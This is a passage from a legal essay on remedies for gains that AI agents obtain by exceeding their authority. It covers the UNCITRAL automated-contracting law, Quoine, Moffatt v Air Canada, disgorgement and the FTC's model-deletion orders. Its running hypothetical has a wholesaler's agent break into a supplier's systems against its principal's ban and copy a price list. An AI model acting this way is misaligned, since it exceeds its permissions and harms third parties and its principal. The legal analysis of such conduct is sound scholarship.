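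In 2024, the UN's commission on international trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Without an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide says that who benefits from the action is one factor that may help identify this person. The benefit therefore helps determine who is bound by the contract, but no one is required to give it up.

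Article 8, which is optional, covers unexpected actions by an agent. Suppose the wholesaler's agent accidentally orders 10,000 pallets instead of 10. The supplier could not rely on the order if the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

Article 8 restricts only the other party. If the agent's surprising action turns out well, the wholesaler can accept the result, so the wholesaler keeps a limited version of the option that ratification provides. Article 8 might also help a supplier whose automated sales system accepts an absurdly low price. The supplier would have to show that the wholesaler knew or should have known about the error, which is difficult if nobody at the wholesaler was monitoring the deal.

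The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed that difficulty in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded. In April 2017, an oversight after a password change cut off Quoine's own trading program from outside prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. For such occasions, B2C2's software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software accepted that price while automatically closing two customers' positions. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

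B2C2 won that claim. Its software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. He had set the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2, not to exploit other traders' mistakes. The customers' mistake was also about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

B2C2's software had not exceeded anyone's permission, so the court in *Quoine* did not decide what happens to profits an agent makes by doing so. But the court's focus on the programmer would help a principal that wants to keep such profits. In the wholesaler's case, nobody who built or configured the agent planned the intrusion, and the code contained no instruction to carry it out.

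Lord Mance dissented and would have allowed the trades to be cancelled. B2C2 had recognized a major malfunction when it saw the results the next morning, no third party had acquired rights, and the trades were easy to reverse. He wrote that certainty in contracts mattered but that justice sometimes mattered more. His approach suits AI agents better because it takes into account what a company does with a windfall once its staff learn about it. The wholesaler's managers can decide not to profit from an intrusion they have discovered, even though they may be unable to predict it.

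*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known case about a company's responsibility for what its chatbot says. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 with the discount, and the tribunal awarded the C$650.88 difference, plus interest and fees.

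The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misled Moffatt, and it based the award on Moffatt's loss rather than enforcing the chatbot's statement as a contract. That loss happened to equal the extra fare the airline had collected. A customer who would have paid full price anyway would probably have recovered nothing, leaving the airline with the money. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautions that the decision is low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

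### Would people still deal with AI agents?

A remedy that can undo contracts may seem bad for commerce. If a deal can be undone months later because of something an agent did, sellers might demand proof of the agent's authority or refuse to deal with agents at all.

This concern is justified if the contract is void for both sides. It is much weaker under the other three treatments, because an innocent supplier can always hold the wholesaler to the deal. The supplier does not need to investigate the agent to protect itself, since it gets at least what it bargained for even if the agent acted without authority.

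The wholesaler's customers would still face some uncertainty. A shop that bought the goods in good faith, without knowing of the intrusion, should not have to return them. A court could let the shop keep them and take the wholesaler's gain in money instead. But if the supplier cancels before delivery, the shop may have to find another source and claim any loss from the wholesaler.

Suppliers could also abuse the remedy. A supplier that regretted its price might allege an intrusion and demand the agent's logs, hoping to find an excuse to cancel. The supplier should therefore have to prove that the agent overreached and that the overreach was connected to the deal, and should have perhaps 30 days to cancel after learning what happened.

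Sellers may still want proof of authority for large purchases, and signed payment mandates could make this easy to check. Apparent authority doesn't protect companies that deal with the US government, which gives them a reason to check who is signing, but companies still sell to it.

### Putting the bar into contracts

Businesses could adopt much of the remedy without waiting for legislation. The Model Law allows parties to agree on their own rules for unexpected actions, and UNCITRAL gives the example of trading platforms that reverse erroneous transactions. An online marketplace could include a similar rule for agents that exceed their authority in the terms that every buyer and seller accepts.

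Under such a rule, a seller could cancel an undelivered order if the buyer's agent had entered the seller's systems without permission and used what it found. For goods already delivered, the buyer would pay the difference between the contract price and the market price, $20,000 in the example. The buyer would also have to delete any copied data and preserve the agent's logs for an independent reviewer to examine.

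A marketplace should put the clause in its main agreement and state that it overrides any promise that sales are final. Quoine had published a risk statement saying that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value," but its main agreement described filled orders as "irreversible." The Singapore Court of Appeal held that none of the contractual documents gave Quoine a right to cancel.

American courts also generally refuse to enforce agreed damages as a penalty if they are out of proportion to the expected or actual harm. A clause that made the wholesaler forfeit both the goods and its $80,000 would be vulnerable. An adjustment to the market price is easier to defend because it approximates the supplier's loss on the sale, but a court could still examine its effect, whatever the contract calls it.

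Contracts would also have to cover the companies behind the agent. The wholesaler could pass the same duties on to its software provider, which could seek matching terms from the AI developer. A large buyer might refuse such terms from a small supplier, but a marketplace could require them of everyone who joins.

These clauses protect only the parties to a contract and anyone the contract expressly benefits. If the agent had copied the supplier's price list and then bought from a competitor outside the marketplace, the supplier might have no agreement to enforce. It would need a remedy that the law imposes regardless of consent.

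## Taking away profits: disgorgement and clawback

Disgorgement is one such remedy. A court orders the defendant to give up the profit from a wrong, regardless of how much the victim lost, and the two need not have had a contract. But courts usually look for some fault before they take a defendant's whole profit, and fault may be hard to show here because the wholesaler had forbidden the intrusion. Under a few rules in trust and securities law, people who did nothing blameworthy must still give up their gains, and these rules are better guides to what a bar on benefiting would involve.

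### From a principle to an amount

Section 3 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment (2011) states, "A person is not permitted to profit by his own wrong." Under section 51, the wrongdoer usually owes the net profit attributable to the wrong. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that the claimant must offer evidence for a reasonable approximation of that profit, and that courts leave out gains that are too remote from the wrong. The aim is to eliminate the profit without adding a penalty. A victim whose loss exceeds the wrongdoer's gain can ask for ordinary damages instead.

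Several of the classic cases concern people who had permission to do one thing and did another. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a ruling on securities fraud, cites some of them. In *Raven Red Ash Coal Co. v. Ball* (1946), a Virginia company had the right to cross a man's land to carry coal from a particular tract, but the railroad it built there also carried coal from other tracts. The landowner admitted he had suffered almost no harm, but he received $500 as the fair value of what the company had gained. In *Corey v. Struve* (1915), tenants in California were allowed to plow beet tops into the soil as fertilizer. They sold the tops as cattle feed instead and had to hand over the proceeds, although both sides agreed that the landlord had lost nothing.

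The coal company is like the supplier's regular customer, who may open the price list to place orders but whose agent copies it to train a pricing model. Arguing that the supplier lost nothing would not help the customer much.

How much a defendant owes depends partly on what they knew. Under section 51, a conscious wrongdoer, meaning someone who knows of the wrong or goes ahead despite a known risk of it, owes the net profit. Someone who violates another's rights unknowingly owes at least the market value of what they took, which may be what a license would have cost. People who received a benefit without doing anything wrong are treated more leniently still, and can often reduce the claim by showing that they have since spent the money in good faith.

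Suppose the wholesaler resells the goods for $100,000 and spends $2,000 on delivery and sales. Its net profit is:

$100,000 − $80,000 − $2,000 = $18,000

Some of this $18,000 may have nothing to do with the price list. If honest bargaining would have brought the price down to $95,000, the wholesaler would have made $3,000 anyway, and the list accounts for the other $15,000. If the wholesaler was a conscious wrongdoer, it owes that $15,000, plus any extra profit from its pricing model. If it did not know about the intrusion, and a license to use such a list would have cost $4,000, it may owe only the $4,000 and keep the other $11,000.

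Nobody at the wholesaler knew where the list came from when the agent signed the contract. The law would normally attribute a human buyer's knowledge to the employer, but if an AI agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant, it has no knowledge to attribute. The wholesaler would then become a conscious wrongdoer only once its staff learned the list's source and kept using it, though it might qualify earlier if it ran its agents knowing that they tended to enter closed systems.

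*Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015) supports that second possibility. Nebraska had used more water from the Republican River than an agreement between the states allowed. It knew there was a substantial risk of breaking the agreement and took too few precautions, although it had not set out to break it. The US Supreme Court ordered it to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million to take away part of its gain. A company that sets a limit for its agents and then watches them exceed it month after month is in much the same position. But ordinary disgorgement probably leaves the company with most of the profit the first time an agent does something nobody foresaw.

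### Honest fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, such as a trustee, a company director or a human agent. Fiduciaries may not keep a profit they made from their position without permission, even if they acted honestly.

The leading English case is *Boardman v. Phipps* (1966). Tom Boardman was the lawyer for a family trust that owned a minority of the shares in a poorly run textile company. While representing the trust, he learned that the shares were worth much more than their price. The trustees would not buy more, so Boardman and a family member bought control with their own money and turned the company around. They made about £75,000, and the trust made about £47,000 on the shares it already held. Another family member sued. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, accepted that Boardman had acted honestly but held by three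 votes to two that he and his co-investor had to give up their profit.

Courts accept this result, though it seems hard on a man who had made the trust richer, because fiduciaries control most of the evidence about their own motives. If trustees could keep any profit that the trust could not have obtained, they would also be tempted to find reasons why the trust could not have obtained it. The UK Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule in *Rukhadze v. Recovery Partners* (2025) and declined to let fiduciaries keep a profit by showing that they would have made it anyway. Judges soften the rule by allowing fiduciaries payment for honest work. Boardman received a generous allowance for his effort and skill, and an exclusion remedy could give the wholesaler similar credit for whatever it added to the goods before reselling them.

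*Snepp v. United States* (1980) is the best-known American example of a court taking a fiduciary's gain. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publication, but he published a book without submitting it. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information, so it would have struggled to prove a financial loss. The Supreme Court imposed a constructive trust on the book's proceeds, which meant Snepp held them for the government.

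In a passage reproduced in Oxford University Press' *Snepp v. United States* (2013), the Court called nominal damages "a hollow alternative, certain to deter no one," and warned that punitive damages might match neither the government's harm nor Snepp's gain. It considered taking the proceeds a better fit for the wrong. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the agency would have had to clear a book with no secrets in it, so Snepp's earnings did not come from skipping the review. Snepp broke his agreement deliberately, so his case is good authority for recovery without proof of loss but not for recovery without fault, for which *Boardman* is the stronger precedent.

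Neither case helps the supplier directly, because the wholesaler owed it no loyalty. The fiduciary rule would do more for the user in Riedl and Desai's example, who overpaid because of the deployer's deal with a seller. If a court treated the deployer as the user's fiduciary, the user could claim whatever the seller had paid the deployer, without showing that anyone meant to overcharge.

### Insiders and executives

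Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers directors, officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a listed company's shares. If one of them buys and sells the company's shares within six months, in either order, the company can recover the profit, whether or not the insider used confidential information. Congress wrote the rule this way because it thought that insiders often traded on such information and that outsiders could rarely prove it. In *Reliance Electric v. Emerson Electric* (1972), the Supreme Court described the section as a flat rule for a class of trades in which the possibility of abuse seemed "intolerably great."

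The rule can be harsh on an insider who had no inside information, because courts match the lowest purchase price with the highest sale price and ignore the losses. Suppose a director trades 1,000 shares at a time, buying at $20, selling at $15, buying again at $10 and selling at $8. The director has lost $7,000, but a court would match the $10 purchase with the $15 sale and order the director to pay the company $5,000. Section 16(b) does not cover an insider who trades on inside information but waits seven months to sell, although other laws might.

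Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2022, requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have a clawback policy, meaning a policy for taking back money already paid to executives. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any bonus money that its executive officers received because of the wrong figures. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rule 10D-1 Regarding Clawbacks of Executive Compensation* gives the example of an executive who received $200,000 but would have earned $150,000 on the corrected figures, and so must return $50,000.

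An older clawback law, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers only the chief executive and chief financial officer and applies only when misconduct caused the correction. Rule 10D-1 applies regardless of fault, as JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules* explains. The SEC reasoned that officers "should not be entitled to retain" pay that the company had awarded by mistake, as quoted in Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022). Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, stressed that the officers had never been entitled to the money, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Compensation Clawbacks*. On that view, the rule does not punish officers, so it does not matter whether they were at fault.

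Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented and called the rule too broad and too prescriptive. A blameless executive who runs a company's factories may have to repay a bonus because of an error in the accounts department, and the amount due is not reduced for tax already paid on it. Marsh's *Perils broaden as SEC finalizes clawback rules* points out that executives can have to repay even if they were not indirectly responsible for the error. A company may forgo recovery in a few circumstances, such as when recovering the money would cost more than it brought in.

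The wholesaler is more like this executive than like a trustee or a short-term trader. Insiders can avoid liability by holding their shares for six months, but the executive cannot check every figure, and the wholesaler cannot predict everything its agent will do. Gensler's argument also applies easily to the wholesaler, which was never entitled to a price advantage taken from the supplier's files. The argument is less convincing for profit that the wholesaler earned by its own efforts, and a fair rule would let it keep that profit, just as the executive keeps the $150,000.

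Two details of Rule 10D-1 would be worth copying. First, the rule bars companies from reimbursing executives for the pay they lose or buying them insurance against losing it. If the wholesaler could insure its gains from overreach, the remedy would cost it no more than the premium. Second, the rule leaves boards little discretion over whether to pursue their own executives. A wholesaler deciding whether its own profits came from overreach would have an even worse conflict of interest than a board does.

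But the rule depends on a company correcting its published accounts, which is difficult to hide. Nothing similar happens when an AI agent copies a file, so a no-fault rule would depend on outsiders inspecting the agent's logs.

### Who can obtain the profits

The supplier can sue for the wholesaler's profits if the intrusion violated one of the supplier's legal rights, such as its rights in a trade secret. A government agency can seek those profits only if a statute authorizes it to, and the US Supreme Court has interpreted such statutes strictly.

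For decades, the SEC persuaded lower courts to order disgorgement in fraud cases although no statute mentioned it. The money often went to the Treasury, and some orders exceeded the defendant's gains. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed disgorgement to continue as equitable relief, a category of flexible remedies that includes injunctions, but only within equity's traditional limits. The SEC could take net profits, not total revenue, and had to seek the money for the victims.

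Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had run frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, tried to build on that ruling. When the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, he argued that there were no victims because the agency had not shown that any investor lost money. The appeals courts had split on this point. On June 4, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that when a wrongdoer gains but the victim is no poorer, a court must either strip the gain or let the wrongdoer keep it, and that courts of equity have traditionally stripped it.

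This is the strongest recent statement of the idea behind an exclusion remedy, and its general principles apply well beyond securities law. It would defeat an argument that the wholesaler should pay only the supplier's $3,000 loss. It leaves open whether the remedy requires fault, because Sripetch had consented to a fraud judgment against him.

Congress rewrote the SEC's powers soon after *Liu*, and the Court left open whether the agency must still seek the money for victims. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring, argued that the rewritten statute makes disgorgement a legal remedy, so defendants have a right to a jury. If the Court adopts his view, principals might claim the same right under a statute that created an exclusion remedy for AI agents, at least where it required them to pay money.

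The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has weaker powers to recover money. A trial court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies made deceptive payday loans, to pay $1.27 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) because the FTC had relied on a provision that mentions only injunctions. The agency can still obtain money for consumers, but it generally has to complete its own administrative proceedings first and then meet further conditions in court. It could therefore go straight to a judge to stop a company from using a reckless AI agent, but not to collect what the agent had earned.

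California's position has changed. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which is broad enough to cover many kinds of overreach. The plaintiff in *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003) represented a manufacturer that hoped to sell radar equipment to South Korea, and it expected a commission of more than $30 million. South Korea bought from a competitor that later became part of Lockheed Martin, allegedly after the competitor's human agent bribed officials. Korea Supply asked the Supreme Court of California for Lockheed's profits on the sale.

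The court refused because private plaintiffs could use the Unfair Competition Law only to recover money or property that was theirs, and Lockheed's profits had never belonged to Korea Supply. Korea Supply could still pursue a separate claim for its lost commission. The wholesaler's supplier would face the same obstacle, because it never owned the profit on the resale.

In 2023 the California legislature authorized courts to award disgorgement when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law or the false advertising law (Government Code section 12527.6). The court must take into account any penalties and restitution it has also ordered. The attorney general can therefore obtain profits despite *Korea Supply*, which matters for California's claim against OpenAI. Local prosecutors and private plaintiffs still cannot do so under this law.

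The statute does not define disgorgement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1366 (Maienschein)* (2023), an analysis of the bill, describes it as giving up profits to make illegal conduct unprofitable. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *California*, describes it as repaying "all amounts obtained" through illegal acts. For the wholesaler's resale, the first description would mean giving up $18,000 and the second $100,000. *Liu* does not bind a California court interpreting a state statute, but net profit is the better reading, since an order for the full $100,000 would also take the money the wholesaler had already paid the supplier.

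The money goes into a fund for consumers who won restitution from another defendant that could not pay. The committee had in mind cases like that of Paul Blanco's Good Car Co., a chain of car dealerships whose customers received little or none of the $20 million judgment California won against it. This is a sensible use of the proceeds, but it does not help a supplier whose files an AI agent has copied.

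### Knowledge, time and capability

When the gain is money, disgorgement already achieves much of what an exclusion remedy would. A court can take the profit on the wholesaler's contract or the software company's commission, and after *Sripetch* the supplier should not need to show a matching loss. The main change needed is dropping the fault requirement, as Rule 10D-1 did for executive pay. Disgorgement works less well for other kinds of gain because it results in an order to pay a sum, which may be tiny, impossible to determine or irrelevant.

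Saved time is the easiest of these benefits to value. In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen Co.* (1946), an egg company in Washington state used another man's egg-washing machine without permission. He had no use for the machine at the time, but the company had to pay him for the labor it had saved. If the wholesaler's agent saved a buyer 80 hours of research at $40 an hour, a court could value the benefit at $3,200. That figure would be far too low if the time saved let the wholesaler sign the contract before a competitor did, and the wholesaler's accounts would not show how much it gained by signing first.

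Knowledge may produce no profit before the case ends. If the supplier discovers the intrusion before the wholesaler has bought anything, there is no profit to hand over, but the wholesaler's buyers still know the prices and can use them next year. Or suppose an AI developer's agent copies a rival's unpublished test results, which show that an expensive line of research is a dead end. The developer drops the research and saves a great deal of money, but never sells a product based on the results. To calculate the savings, a court would have to guess how long the developer would otherwise have continued.

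When the gain is a more capable model, it is hard to determine what share of the profits came from the unlawful data. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), a man in Kentucky ran tours of a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbor's land. The neighbor had no way into the cave and had lost nothing, but the court awarded him a third of the profits. A surveyor could measure how much of the cave lay under each property, but there is no comparable boundary in the wholesaler's pricing model between what it learned from the supplier's list and what it learned from years of the wholesaler's own sales. A court could order the model deleted instead, but Wilf-Townsend objects that this can destroy far more value than the unlawful data contributed, which is the kind of penalty that disgorgement is supposed to avoid.

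Even a perfectly calculated payment covers only past profits. If the wholesaler pays over everything it has earned from the list but keeps the file, it can profit from the list again. The supplier would have to sue repeatedly or also ask for an injunction. An exclusion remedy would have to combine the payment with a ban on using the list from the start.

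## Data obtained without permission and the models trained on it

Even if the wholesaler hands over its profits and deletes the supplier's price list, it still has a pricing model trained on the list. The FTC has faced the same problem with personal data, and since 2019 it has often ordered companies to destroy the models they built with that data. Model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is the closest thing in current law to a bar on derived benefits. It looks most excessive when the unlawful data is a tiny share of the total, as it would if the stolen list made up only 0.1% of the pricing model's training data, or 5,000 prices out of 5 million.

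### How the FTC came to order models deleted

The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The firm had used a Facebook app to collect information on more than 50 million people while claiming not to collect anything that identified them, and it used the data to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. In November 2019 the FTC ordered it to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data (quoted in Wilf-Townsend). The firm had already shut down and did not oppose the order (Lee, 2025, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*).

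Two months earlier, the FTC had fined Google for collecting children's data through YouTube without their parents' consent, but let it keep what it had built with the data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not remove the value that "ill-gotten data" had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm.

Chopra was happier with the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had trained facial recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users about their control over facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. Chopra called this an important course correction.

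The FTC used similar wording against the weight-loss company WW in 2022 and the education company Edmodo in 2023, both over children's data. It did so again that year against the camera maker Ring, whose employees could watch customers' private videos. Ring's order exempted models that were "technically infeasible" to delete.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, extended the remedy to a company accused of misusing a system rather than collecting data improperly. Rite Aid had used facial recognition systems from two outside vendors to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that it did too little to prevent false matches. The settlement, announced in December 2023, required Rite Aid to delete its customers' photos and videos and any models derived from them, and to instruct other companies that had received the images to do the same.

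Similar orders followed until at least January 2025, when the FTC settled with the location data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. But the agency has not sought deletion of models in every case where it could have. Amazon had kept recordings of children's voices from its Alexa devices and used them to train voice recognition. The FTC's 2023 order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models, but let it keep the models it already had.

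In March 2026 the FTC settled another case that seemed well suited to model deletion. According to the FTC's announcement, the dating site OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving an unrelated company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information. OkCupid's founders had invested in that company. The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices. The announced terms do not require anyone to delete data or models, and they do not name the company that received the photos.

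Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai received the photos in 2014 and used them to train facial recognition models. In April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and it told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models too. It did not say how long it had used the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether other models derived from the photos survive elsewhere. Deletion this late prevents future benefits but lets a company keep whatever it earned in the meantime.

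Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) describes the case as the FTC's first privacy action of this kind under Andrew Ferguson and notes that the settlement, unlike many earlier orders, imposes no compliance program. Companies can no longer assume that the FTC will ask for model deletion, though one mild settlement does not prove that the agency has abandoned that remedy.

The legal basis for these orders is also uncertain. Almost all of them came from settlements, so no company has made the FTC defend its authority in court. The 2021 decision in *AMG Capital* limited the agency's power to recover money, but Wilf-Townsend thinks it could still defend its authority to order deletion, because deletion controls future conduct and involves no payment. Margot Kaminski, a law professor writing in Jotwell, suggests that the FTC may have been building a replacement for the power it lost.

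Others have begun to ask for this remedy. Texas sought it in its facial recognition lawsuit against Meta, but the settlement did not include it. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles, under a section of the Copyright Act that lets judges order the destruction of items used to make infringing copies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a framework for litigators, courts and policymakers, recommends data deletion and disgorgement, among other remedies, for harms from social media and AI chatbots.

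### What "in whole or in part" covers, and why its defenders want it

The FTC's wording covers any model that originates "in part" from unlawful data, so one unlawful record among millions is enough. The order would apply whatever the model's purpose, even if the wholesaler used the same model to forecast demand for garden furniture, which the supplier doesn't sell.

The Cambridge Analytica order also covered "any information or work product," which need not be a model. A spreadsheet of target prices that the wholesaler's buyers compiled from the list would qualify. A second model that the wholesaler trained on the first model's output would arguably qualify too, since it would also originate partly from the list.

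Defenders of deletion argue that anything less leaves the wrongdoer with the gain. Rebecca Slaughter, who championed the remedy as an FTC commissioner, wrote that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data "or any algorithm developed using it." Companies usually want data to build something, and once they have built it, losing the data may do them little harm. A model can also help train its successors, so a company that keeps one retains some of its advantage even after the model is out of date.

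Tiffany Li, a law professor, calls what remains in a model after its training data is deleted an "algorithmic shadow." The model can still make inferences from the data, and sometimes it can reproduce the data itself. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 passages that ChatGPT had memorized word for word. In the wholesaler's case, the shadow is the model's estimate of the lowest price the supplier will accept. The supplier would face that estimate in every negotiation, even if the wholesaler no longer had the file.

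A large enough fine might deter companies equally well, but a regulator would have to estimate what the model was worth and how likely the company was to be caught, which deletion makes unnecessary. Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, defend deletion as a deterrent, and in the 2024 version they argue that it would make companies keep better track of what is in their datasets. This matters for AI agents, which may copy thousands of files that no employee has looked at. If the wholesaler could lose its model over one file obtained without permission, it would have a strong reason to check where its agent's files came from before training on them.

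### Wilf-Townsend's case against "no bad bytes"

Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this but thinks the FTC's wording goes too far. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. FTC officials have justified deletion by comparing it to disgorgement, but a court ordering disgorgement takes only the profit from the wrong. The FTC's wording requires no evidence that the unlawful data made the model more valuable.

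That gap did little harm in the early cases. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had built specialized tools largely out of the data they misused, so the value of the model roughly matched the gain. The match is much weaker for large language models. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the reported training data of OpenAI's GPT-4. If including those works had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would have required OpenAI to destroy the whole model, even though it could have written code and translated documents almost as well without them.

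He expects two bad effects. Companies might not build useful models at all if they could lose everything for unlawfully using a single 500-word blog post. Private plaintiffs with small claims could also demand large settlements by threatening a company's most valuable asset, and they have little reason to use that threat sparingly, as a public agency might.

Wilf-Townsend would have judges begin by asking roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, judges should consider three further matters before ordering it:

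- **Culpability.** A company that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law has a weaker claim to keep its model than one that reasonably trusted a supplier's account of where a dataset came from.
- **Hardship.** The judge should compare the harm the model will go on causing the victim with the cost of destroying it, including the cost to the public.
- **Alternatives.** Filters, further training, a compulsory license fee or machine unlearning (altering a trained model so that it forgets particular data) might be enough.

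He draws the hardship test partly from cases about buildings. When someone unknowingly builds a few inches over a neighbor's boundary, judges often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land. Similarly, a person who mistakenly makes something valuable out of another's lumber may keep the product and pay for the wood. Under this approach, the wholesaler might keep its model and pay the $4,000 that a license to use the list would have cost.

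The wholesaler's innocence is doubtful, however. Its written prohibition shows that it did not want the intrusion, but its own staff chose to train the model on another company's confidential price list. If they knew how the agent had obtained the list, they are like someone who knowingly builds on a neighbor's land, and courts are much more willing to order a building removed in that case. If they never asked, they were at least careless. A judge should therefore consider what the wholesaler knew when it trained the model as well as when the agent broke in.

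Kaminski doubts that the first step of the test is workable. Deletion is attractive because it spares courts from valuing data, but Wilf-Townsend would require them to do so anyway. The wholesaler's model shows how hard valuation can be. The list is 0.1% of the training data, but it may be the only part that shows what this supplier will accept, so it could account for much more than 0.1% of the model's value.

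Asking what it would cost to rebuild the model without the unlawful data avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose the wholesaler spent $400,000 on its model, mostly on collecting and cleaning its own sales records, which it still has. Training a new version without the list might cost $10,000. The table's second column uses an estimate, cited by Wilf-Townsend, that GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train, and assumes that retraining it would cost the same.

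| | Wholesaler's pricing model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $400,000 | $78 million |
| 0.1% of that cost | $400 | $78,000 |
| Cost of training again without the data | $10,000 | $78 million |

An order to delete the model would in effect cost the wholesaler $10,000, the price of training it again. That is more than the list's share by volume but hardly ruinous, and retraining without the list removes the benefit without anyone having to decide what the list was worth. If the wholesaler had saved a version of the model from before it added the list, it could go back to that version at almost no cost. For the developer of the large model, the same order would cost a thousand times the data's share. Wilf-Townsend's objection is therefore strongest for a small number of very expensive models, and an exclusion remedy could order retraining by default but allow exceptions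 when the cost is extreme.

The exceptions should not let the principal keep the gain for free. A developer excused from retraining should still pay for the data it took and accept limits on how the model is used.

### Lee's distinction between making a model and using it

Lee argues that the term "algorithmic disgorgement" now covers "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics" (quoted in Jotwell). The first targets models because of how a company made them, as with Cambridge Analytica, and rests on the same idea as the exclusionary rule. The second targets models because of what they do in use, and is more like a product recall.

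Amazon built a tool for screening job applicants that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers corrected for particular terms but could not be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned it. Lee considers deletion a good response to a tool like this, even if the company obtained every résumé lawfully, because the tool's only realistic use was likely to be illegal.

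The exclusion remedy would not apply if the wholesaler's model had learned only from lawful data but recommended prices that illegally discriminated against some customers. A regulator might have good reason to withdraw the model, but the wholesaler would not be holding anything its agent had taken without permission.

Lee thinks regulators often use deletion where it does not fit, and her main example is Rite Aid. The company had put its system mostly in stores in areas where white people were not the largest group, and its employees confronted customers based on poor matches. Deleting models trained on the camera footage would not change either practice. Rite Aid wanted to catch shoplifters, and the footage was a by-product.

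The wholesaler could make a similar argument, since its agent copied the list to get a good price, not to train a model. That argument works better against punishing the wholesaler than against taking away the benefit. Rite Aid may not have trained any model on its footage, but the wholesaler did train one on the list and now gets better prices because of it. An exclusion remedy should therefore depend on what the principal did with the data as well as why the agent took it.

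Lee also objects that many companies may be involved in turning the data into a finished product, so deletion may barely affect the company that broke the law if another owns the model. Deletion may also harm businesses that did nothing wrong but rely on the model, especially if it is a general-purpose model on which others have built products. And a company that had obeyed the law might have built a similar model from other data, so having no model is not the only fair comparison.

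The OkCupid case illustrates the first of these problems, because Clarifai lost the models even though OkCupid had broken the promises to its users. A South Korean case had a similar result. In January 2025 the country's privacy regulator found that KakaoPay and Apple Pay had sent Alipay the personal information of about 40 million KakaoPay users without proper consent. Alipay had used the information to build a model that predicted which users were likely to run short of funds. As Lee recounts, the regulator fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay but ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

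These outcomes make sense if deletion is meant to take back a benefit, though they look unfair if it is a punishment. Clarifai and Alipay held the models, so only they could give them up. The companies that had broken their promises could face separate penalties. If recipients could keep what they built, the wholesaler could have another firm train the model and then rent it from that firm.

The harm to other users of a model is harder to justify. Suppose 40 shops pay to use the wholesaler's model to set their own prices. They did nothing wrong, and some may have no alternative ready. A court could give the wholesaler two months to replace the model before shutting it down, and make it give up the portion of the shops' payments during that time that is attributable to the list. If the wholesaler built its model by adapting an AI developer's general-purpose model, the order should cover only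 the adapted version. The developer's original was not trained on the list, and thousands of other businesses may depend on it.

### Orders that leave the model in place

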